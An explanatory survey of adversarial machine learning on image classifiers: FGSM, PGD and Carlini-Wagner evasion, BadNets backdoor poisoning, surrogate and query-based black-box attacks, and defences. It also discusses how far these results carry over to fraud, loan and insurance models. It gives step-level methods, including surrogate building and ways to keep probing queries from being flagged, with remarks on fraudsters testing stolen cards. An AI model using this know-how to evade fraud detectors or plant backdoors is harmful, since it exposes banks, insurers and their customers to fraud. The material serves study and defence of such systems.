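# Poisoning and evasion attacks in computer vision, and whether their results carry over to payments, credit and insurance

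## The two attacks, and how a payment, loan or claim is scored

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. Spam filters were an early target, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to get unwanted messages past the simpler ones. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to calculate such evasions for neural networks, and researchers soon did most of their testing on images. More than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

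Banks, lenders and insurers also use models to pick out payments to stop, loans to refuse and claims to query. Global losses to card-payment fraud reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests of fraud and credit models under attack. How much we can learn about these financial models from the image experiments is an open question, and the answer depends on details of both.

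### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a picture, the input is a long list of numbers giving each pixel's brightness; for a payment, it is a row of fields. A typical image network returns a probability for every label, and its answer is the label with the highest one. The function's behavior depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, and training is the search for good values of them.

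Training needs two things. The training set is a collection of examples with their correct labels. The loss is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The training algorithm looks for the parameters θ that make the total loss over the training set as small as it can:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th example, zᵢ is its correct label, F_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output and L is the loss. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises or falls when that parameter changes slightly. Training repeatedly uses the gradient to move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

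Anyone who has the model can also hold θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image, this gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. An attacker can therefore change the examples or labels inside the sum, which produces a different θ*, or change an input after training, which leaves θ* alone and alters only the model's answer to that input.

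### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only its sign (up or down) and moved every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the picture looked the same to a person. A shift of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The cap on how far an attack may move the input is its perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon).

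A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop-sign images, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on the mixture. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on unaltered images. When the square was present, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

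This kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor. The first pair of numbers shows why it is dangerous: a customer who checks the model on clean images sees almost nothing wrong. Other poisoning attacks use no trigger, and instead lower accuracy across the board or change the answer for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack requires more of the attacker than either of these, because someone has to access the training data beforehand and later place the trigger in the input. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is a contractor hired to do all of the training, which gives them about as much control as an attacker can have.

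### Stating who the attacker is

Neither result means much without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by goal. Integrity attacks make the system return the answer the attacker wants, availability attacks stop it from serving other people, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. Evasion and backdoors are integrity attacks. Image researchers also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label. For a fraudster the two are the same, because a fraud detector has only two labels and the fraudster wants "genuine".

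A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the answers the model returns, and grey-box covers everything in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. In one grey-box case particularly relevant to finance, the attacker does not have the model but knows which features it uses and holds data resembling its training set.

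These words do not always mean the same thing in banking papers. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, describe an earlier study of a banking fraud detector. The "black-box" attacker in that study did not know the detector or its training data, but knew the past transactions on the victim's card and had a similar dataset. A black-box attacker against an image API starts with much less information.

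The listed attacker capabilities range from changing inputs when the model is in use, through querying the model and collecting its answers, to inserting training examples, choosing their labels, setting the parameters or editing the source code. Evasion attacks like the panda example require the ability to change an input, while poisoning requires some control over training.

### One card payment, from checkout to retraining

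Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to pay 480 euros to an online electronics shop. The thief submits the raw transaction, which consists of the amount, merchant, time and card number. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control that such a payment may face.

The terminal and a set of blocking rules check the payment first, within milliseconds and before it is authorised. A blocking rule is a fixed condition written by a person, such as one that refuses any online payment above a certain sum from a certain country. Scoring rules and the machine-learning model then run in near real time, to block the card and prevent further frauds. In this design, the thief's 480 euros may already have gone through by the time the model returns its score, which then protects only the rest of the money on the card. Human investigators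 are the last layer.

The model uses both the raw transaction and aggregated features, which the system computes from the history of the card or the terminal. Suppose a cardholder made six payments in the past week, totalling 120 euros, and a thief then makes a payment of 480 euros with the card. The seven-day total rises to 600 euros, and the new payment is 24 times the card's recent average. The thief chose the size of the new payment, but a thief who has only the card number does not know the total of the earlier ones.

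*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a study of an attack that learns by trial and error, represents the system as a function that passes a transaction only if both the rules and the model pass it. The model treats a transaction as suspicious if its score is above a threshold. The rules, model and threshold make up the detector, and an attacker has to get past all of it.

If the score is high enough, the system raises an alert and an investigator may look into the payment, though often nobody does. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, lists as one of the field's central difficulties that investigators check only a small set of transactions in time. For the vast majority, the correct label arrives several days later, once customers have had a chance to report payments they did not make, and this gap is called the label delay.

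Both kinds of label are used in the next round of training, but they are not interchangeable. Investigators' verdicts come quickly but cover only the payments that already looked suspicious. In a 2015 paper, Dal Pozzolo and co-authors got markedly more precise alerts on real transactions by training one classifier on the investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then combining the two. Retraining has to continue because customers change their habits and fraudsters change their methods, which is known as concept drift.

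Fraud is also rare, so claims about a detector's quality are easy to misread. In one widely used public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that labelled every payment genuine would be more than 99.8% accurate but detect no fraud. Researchers therefore prefer PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of alerts that are real frauds) and recall (the share of frauds that raise an alert) across all thresholds.

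### Loans and claims

A loan application is scored in a similar way, but from different data. The applicant reports some fields, such as income or the purpose of the loan. Others come from the lender's own risk score or from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments, and the applicant cannot freely change those. Some fields depend on others. For example, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term. The label is whether the borrower defaulted, which can take months or years to emerge. Defaults are far more common than card fraud. Zeng and colleagues use roughly 1.34 million Lending Club loans, of which 20% defaulted.

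An insurance claim also includes documents, such as a description of the loss, invoices, repair estimates and photographs. A claims handler may well read them, so an altered claim may have to convince a person as well as a model. Lenders and insurers also make few decisions about each customer, because most people apply for a loan or file a claim only now and then, whereas someone may pay by card several times a day.

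### The argument from images to finance

Lunghi and colleagues conclude in a 2023 paper that poisoning and evasion have breached a variety of computer-vision models, but that researchers have not adequately studied several business-critical applications, leaving a gap between theory and practice. They write that attackers of fraud detection systems face significantly different challenges from attackers of image recognition, including a limited budget, features that depend on time, concept drift, and delay in verifying which transactions were fraudulent.

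According to the paper, the same four things that seem reassuring for banks also make good defences harder to build, research is in its infancy, and a skilful attacker could exploit the gap.

The paper is a survey and research agenda with no experiments of its own, so its four differences are best read as hypotheses. An unstudied system may be more or less secure than an image classifier. The paper notes that a bank that underestimates the threat leaves itself open to attack, while one that overestimates it gives up accuracy for robustness it does not need, and so raises more false alarms and misses more ordinary fraud. Much also depends on quantities nobody had measured. For example, a thief with an unlimited supply of stolen cards could use each card once while studying the detector, and the delay in feedback would no longer matter. The paper does not say how many cards a real thief would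 need.

The claim that nobody has studied these attacks is now somewhat out of date. A 2023 paper could cite only a few attacks on fraud detectors. Since then, there has been enough research on attacks against tabular models, which read rows of fields, for a systematic review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025). In 2026, Zeng and colleagues still found that fraud studies used different datasets, models, attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

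### What image attacks take for granted

The panda and the stop sign rest on conditions that image researchers rarely have to spell out:

- The attacker chooses the input freely. Any pixel may take any value within the budget, and the result is still a valid picture.
- The numbers the attacker changes are the numbers the model receives, or very nearly.
- Tests are cheap. An attacker who cannot see inside the model sends it trial images, studies the answers and launches the real attack only when it works. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.
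- The poisoner controls part of the training data, and often the labels as well.
- Failure costs nothing, and any wrong label of the right kind counts as full success.
- The model stays the same while the attacker works on it.
- A person might look at the picture, so the change has to be too small or too innocent to notice. This one makes the attacker's task harder.

Payments, loans and claims may break any of these, and a broken condition can help either side.

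In this field, transferability means that an attack built against one model also works against another. Goodfellow and colleagues measured it with two networks that read handwritten digits, one of them trained to resist adversarial examples. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples built against the resistant one, and the resistant network misclassified 19.6% of those built against the ordinary one. Attackers exploit transferability by training a surrogate model (called an Oracle in the banking papers) as a copy of the real one and perfecting the attack on the copy. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) studies transferability in this sense among models that detect card fraud.

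Whether findings carry over from one application to another is a separate question from transferability. A thief who practises on a home-made copy of a bank's detector relies on transferability. Evidence of transferability between image networks can't show whether the panda finding carries over to card payments.

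## How an image is altered to fool a classifier whose workings are known

An attacker who holds a copy of the model, parameters included, can treat evasion as a search. With the parameters fixed, the attacker looks for a change to the picture, δ, that makes the loss large:

maximise over δ: L(F_θ(x + δ), z), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

Here x is the picture, z is its correct label and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under some chosen distance. Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), so the last condition only ensures that the result is still a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the problem this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

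In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), the first researchers to attack deep image networks, picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the image that would produce it. The exact smallest change is hard to compute for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. They made AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

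"Intriguing properties of neural networks" showed that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. When random noise made handwritten digits barely readable, the classifier was still right about half the time. It got every digit wrong when the changes were about a sixteenth as strong but had been found by searching for ones that would fool it.

### Measuring a change nobody should notice

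Researchers mostly measure δ with one of three distances:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however far each one moved.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels each move a little.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every color value in the picture move by up to eight brightness steps, all at once.

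None of these distances measures what people see. Goodfellow and colleagues give the best argument for L∞, which is that an 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a good classifier should not respond to changes that small. The argument doesn't cover larger changes, so a larger budget rests on a judgement that people would not notice the change or would not mind it. Mądry and colleagues chose their bound to capture perceptual similarity, and left fuller measures to later research. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote that no distance perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it.

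The L∞ bound does not always match what a viewer sees. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left makes no visible difference, but the L∞ change is large if the photograph has a sharp edge. A large budget, meanwhile, allows changes that anyone would notice. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture uniformly grey. Mądry and colleagues found an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which only shows that its attack was weak.

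The usual budget therefore depends on the dataset. Researchers commonly allow 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under heavy interference. They allow 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. One budget can cover a whole picture because every pixel is measured in the same unit, unlike the fields of a payment.

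### One step, many steps and the smallest change

The panda attack used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(F_θ(x), z))

Computing the gradient ∇ₓ L takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attack can use the gradient's sign and ignore its size because, under an L∞ budget, changing one pixel leaves just as much room to change the others. Even a pixel with little effect on the loss can therefore be changed by the full amount allowed. If the loss were linear in the image, no attack within the budget could do better.

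Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε at 0.25 to make a one-layer classifier misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

The loss of a real network curves, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one a short way along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient at each of them:

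xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F_θ(xᵗ), z)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π returns any pixel outside the budget to the budget's edge. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100 out of 255, with ε at 8 brightness levels and α at 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign partway, the pixel reverses direction, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step.

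Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point inside the budget and often repeated it from other points. They expected the search to get stuck because the loss has many separate peaks, but the peaks they found from 100,000 random starting points around individual images had nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients would find much higher ones.

An attack that takes more steps can lower accuracy further. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, accuracy was 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Any figure for a network's robustness therefore depends on the attack used to measure it.

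Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest successful change. Their attack uses the raw scores that a network calculates for each label before it converts them into probabilities. Writing sₖ for the raw score of label k and t for the label the attacker wants, their L2 version is:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( max over k ≠ t of sₖ(x′) − sₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner part of g is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score. While g is positive, the classifier does not yet give the image the label the attacker wants. Once the target has the highest score, g is zero or negative, and the search can focus mainly on shrinking δ. The constant κ sets how far the target's score must exceed the others, so a larger κ gives a more confident wrong answer.

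To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner search over a new variable w and set the altered image x + δ to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and fooling the classifier. They repeat the search with different values of c, taking up to 10,000 steps each time, and look for the smallest c that still succeeds. They then round every pixel to a whole brightness level so that the result can be saved as an image file.

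Carlini and Wagner built L0, L2 and L∞ versions of their attack, and all three succeeded on every image they tried. The gain over simpler methods was clearest when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. On ImageNet, with randomly chosen target labels, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time. A multi-step version of FGSM succeeded 99% of the time, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.01. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack succeeded every time with an average of 0.006. In an extreme case, they changed the label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The attack is often ten to a hundred times slower than earlier ones, but no image took more than a few minutes.

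### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples were rare pockets in the very irregular function a network computes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. If no input may change by more than ε (an L∞ limit), the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε × m × n for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m.

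A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each input then adds only about 0.0003 to the score on average, but together they move it by 0.031 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 47. In logistic regression, which turns such a score into a probability, a shift of 10, from −5 to +5, is enough to raise the probability from under 1% to over 99%.

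Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 in size and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.12, nearly 400 times less than with the attacker's best change. With 30 inputs instead of 150,528, the attacker's best change would move the score by less than 0.01, although a model with so few inputs would normally have much larger weights.

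Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, so how well the linear explanation applies to them is in dispute. Many are made of flat pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more creases along the path from an image to its FGSM version than in a random direction, and treats the basic assumption of the linear explanation as falsified. But when Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the raw score of the target label rose almost steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because the score may rise at a fairly even rate even if the path crosses many creases. The claim that the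 network is flat near each image looks wrong, but adding up many small contributions still approximates how the score changes.

### Patterns people do not see

The linear account explains how a small change can have a large effect, but it explains less about what the network is responding to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the network responds to patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see.

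"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but not after an attack. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, so the model learns non-robust features too.

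In their main experiment, they took a CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, and chose a different label, say "cat". They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then added it to a new training set with that label. They did this to every picture, so every label in the new set looked wrong. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

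A new network trained on the altered images and their new labels scored 63.3% when the labels were picked at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. It should have learned nothing useful if the adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier. In a harder test, the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these images still scored 43.7%.

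This would also explain transferability. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same brittle patterns, so a change that exploits them in one will often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks made for another network.

The account is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged, because other researchers had built adversarial examples that do not exploit such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in a particular set of trained weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the claim that non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should learn good general representations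 from them alone.

The relabelling result is hard to explain unless the changes contain some predictive information, so brittle patterns probably cause much of the problem but not all of it. The definitions are not specific to pixels and would apply equally well to a table of loans, but the evidence comes from photographs.

### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence is to attack the model during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, weighting the loss on ordinary and altered digits equally. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network trained this way still misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence was 81.4%.

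A model that has practised only against a weak attack may be learning that attack's habits. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget came to recognise the narrow set of changes FGSM makes, and had no resistance to PGD. They proposed training against the strongest attack available, which puts the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, z) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), z) ]

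For each batch of training pictures, adversarial training runs projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network, then updates the parameters using the altered pictures. The seven-step PGD used on CIFAR-10 adds seven gradient calculations to every update, so training takes roughly eight times the computation.

On MNIST, the network trained on PGD examples kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest PGD attack tested, with ε at 0.3, and 98.8% on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 45.8%. Small networks trained on PGD examples from the start ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn the ordinary task.

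On Ilyas and colleagues' account, accuracy may drop because robust training forces the network to stop using patterns that are brittle but informative. They add that accuracy need not always drop, since they could construct cases where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists and only robust training finds it.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences had better reported results but were later broken. A successful attack proves that a model is weak, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may just have been a bad one. Carlini and Wagner explain that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound.

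Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on defensive distillation, whose inventors had reported that it cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. The method trains a network with its raw scores divided by a constant, typically 100, and removes the division when the network goes into use. The scores are then about a hundred times larger than normal, which pushes the probability of the top label so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient then gives an attacker no direction in which to change the image, but adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the raw scores instead, and it succeeded on 100% of images.

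Researchers now call this effect gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) covers nine defences from one leading conference that year, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on some form of masking, which attackers could get round. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three forms. Some defences include a step that has no usable gradient, some add randomness so that the gradient changes between runs, and others pass the picture through the network repeatedly until the gradient vanishes or explodes.

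PGD itself could be misled in the same way. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size and its usual loss, which flattens out when a network is very confident. They built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- A version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
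- The same algorithm with a new loss, which divides the correct label's lead over its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the distillation trick has no effect on it.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

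A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks in the package succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models and, for all but one, measured a lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported accuracy of 31.4%. The PGD variant with the usual loss left it at 89.5%, but the variant with the new loss brought it to zero. Adversarial training held up far better. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

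Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on an MNIST model that was proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy against any image change up to a set size. The attack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so the model's true accuracy under the strongest possible attack is between those two figures. Large models for photographs rarely have such proofs, so their measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit.

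### Accuracy under attack in 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that scores every model with AutoAttack. Its maintainers restrict models whose defenses merely hinder gradient-based attacks, and they lower a model's score when an outsider designs a more successful attack for that specific model. The leaderboard remains the reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

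The leaderboard does not list how accurate an ordinary, undefended model would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset and budget.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|
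| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the 44% of 2017. The best model on the leaderboard still misclassifies about one picture in four when an attacker may change each color value by up to eight steps out of 255, even though the task has only ten possible answers. On ImageNet, the best model is wrong on 38 pictures in 100 when the attacker may change each value by half as much.

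The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have different designs, and some had far more training data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss on untouched images was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is rougher because he had to use a related design for more than half the models. These are the best results on RobustBench, but the newest model on its leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

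Measured robustness still depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes new measurements of RobustBench's ImageNet models on 1,000 pictures. For eleven of the models, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps.

Each score also applies to only one distance measure and one budget, and a model hardened against small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that attacks ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard under several distance measures and a range of budgets, to find failures that don't show up in a single score.

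## Fooling image systems without seeing inside them, and on physical objects

Nearly every attack described so far needs the model's gradient, which is computed from its parameters, and a company that sells access to an image system does not publish those. An outsider can compute the gradient on a different model and hope that the resulting image also fools the target, or send the target many images and work out from its outputs how to change an image.

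### Training a surrogate

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a handwriting classifier that returned only a label. MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained it automatically on 50,000 digits, and the attackers knew neither its design nor its parameters. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
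2. Send them to the target and record the label it returns for each.
3. Train a surrogate on those inputs and labels.
4. Make new inputs from the old ones. For each input x with label k, compute how the surrogate's probability for k changes with each pixel, and add x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_k(x)) to the set, with λ = 0.1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then run FGSM on the finished surrogate and send the altered images to the target.

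Step 4 doubles the set each round, so six rounds turned 100 digits into 6,400 inputs. It also places new inputs where the surrogate's output changes fastest, which is where another label from the target is most useful. Surrogates trained on random noise instead of these inputs learned nothing.

The finished surrogate classified 67% of standard test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. Even so, with ε at 0.3, the target misclassified 78.7% of the altered digits. Using a surrogate that started from 150 standard test digits raised the figure to 84.2%. A surrogate can therefore be a poor classifier and still be good for building attacks, as long as its boundaries between labels are roughly where the target's are.

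Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves, and between 64% and 69% of the signs they altered using a surrogate model fooled it. The attack could again change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers now commonly allow on small color photographs. They concluded that the surrogate's design has limited effect, but the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across the nine designs they tried on digits.

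The attack can work with far fewer queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version that extends only a random sample of the inputs in each round. With 800 queries, this version made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.2% of altered inputs and one hosted by Google 88.9%. The platforms were commercial, but the researchers had trained the target models on their own accounts, so nobody was trying to stop the attack.

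### Querying the target

Some systems return a score as well as a label. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by moving one pixel value slightly up and slightly down and comparing the two scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here f is the score, h is a small step and eᵢ is a change to the i-th value alone. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) uses these estimates in a search modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. A full gradient for a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels would take 301,056 queries, so ZOO samples the more important pixels and searches over a reduced set of changes, as Lunghi and colleagues describe. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the score moves in the direction the attacker wants.

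Other systems return only a decision. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the target labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original in small random steps. It keeps a step if the label is still wrong and the picture has come closer. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first version of the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

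HopSkipJump gets more out of each answer. Each round has three parts:

- A binary search between the original picture and the wrongly labelled one finds a point on the boundary, where the label flips.
- The attack tries n small random changes rᵢ around that point and sets zᵢ to +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average (1/n) Σ zᵢrᵢ points roughly towards the side where the label is wrong.
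- The attack takes a large step in that direction and halves it until the label is wrong. The next round starts from there.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran these attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier. They counted a query as flagged if the model still gave the label the attacker wanted to escape. An L2 distance of 10 is equivalent to changing every color value by six or seven brightness steps.

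| Attack | Distance reached | Median queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 74% |

RayS moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and flips the direction for one rectangle of pixels at a time.

All of these attacks use the results from one round to choose the images for the next. The attacker therefore needs results for hundreds or thousands of versions of a single picture, cheaply and almost immediately. HopSkipJump can send its random changes in a batch, but it still has to wait for results between rounds. The results must be consistent, because a binary search goes wrong if the owner updates the model halfway through, and a rejected image must leave the attacker no worse off than an accepted one.

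Debenedetti and colleagues doubted the last of these conditions. A social network that catches an explicit picture may suspend the account, and a fraudster who tests with stolen cards will have some of them blocked. The researchers proposed measuring an attack by total queries × the base cost + flagged queries × the extra cost of being caught. The random changes that an attack tries near the boundary are hard to make stealthier, because about half of them land on the rejected side and are flagged. The binary search is easier to fix, because an attacker can start on the accepted side and move in small steps until the first rejection, which locates the boundary with one flagged query.

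With this kind of search, the researchers cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but RayS then needed two to three times as many accepted queries, and HopSkipJump 350 to 1,400 times as many. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that the stealthy attacks need millions of accepted queries for every hundred flagged, which is also expensive, and proposes attacks that can balance flagged and accepted queries at any ratio.

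Debenedetti and colleagues then tried RayS on a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 pictures. Their stealthy version needed a median of 79 flagged queries, against 172 for the original, but it changed each picture by 32/255. On the research models, 103 to 181 flagged queries had been enough for a change of 8/255. The larger changes were visible, though the pictures were still recognisably explicit. The changes were probably larger because a real service accepts only whole brightness levels, and the attack relies on smaller differences. Carlini's 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, had listed unknown image processing among the differences between a live content filter and a laboratory model. The commercial detector also charged the same for every query, so even this test did not penalise failure.

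### Commercial multimodal models

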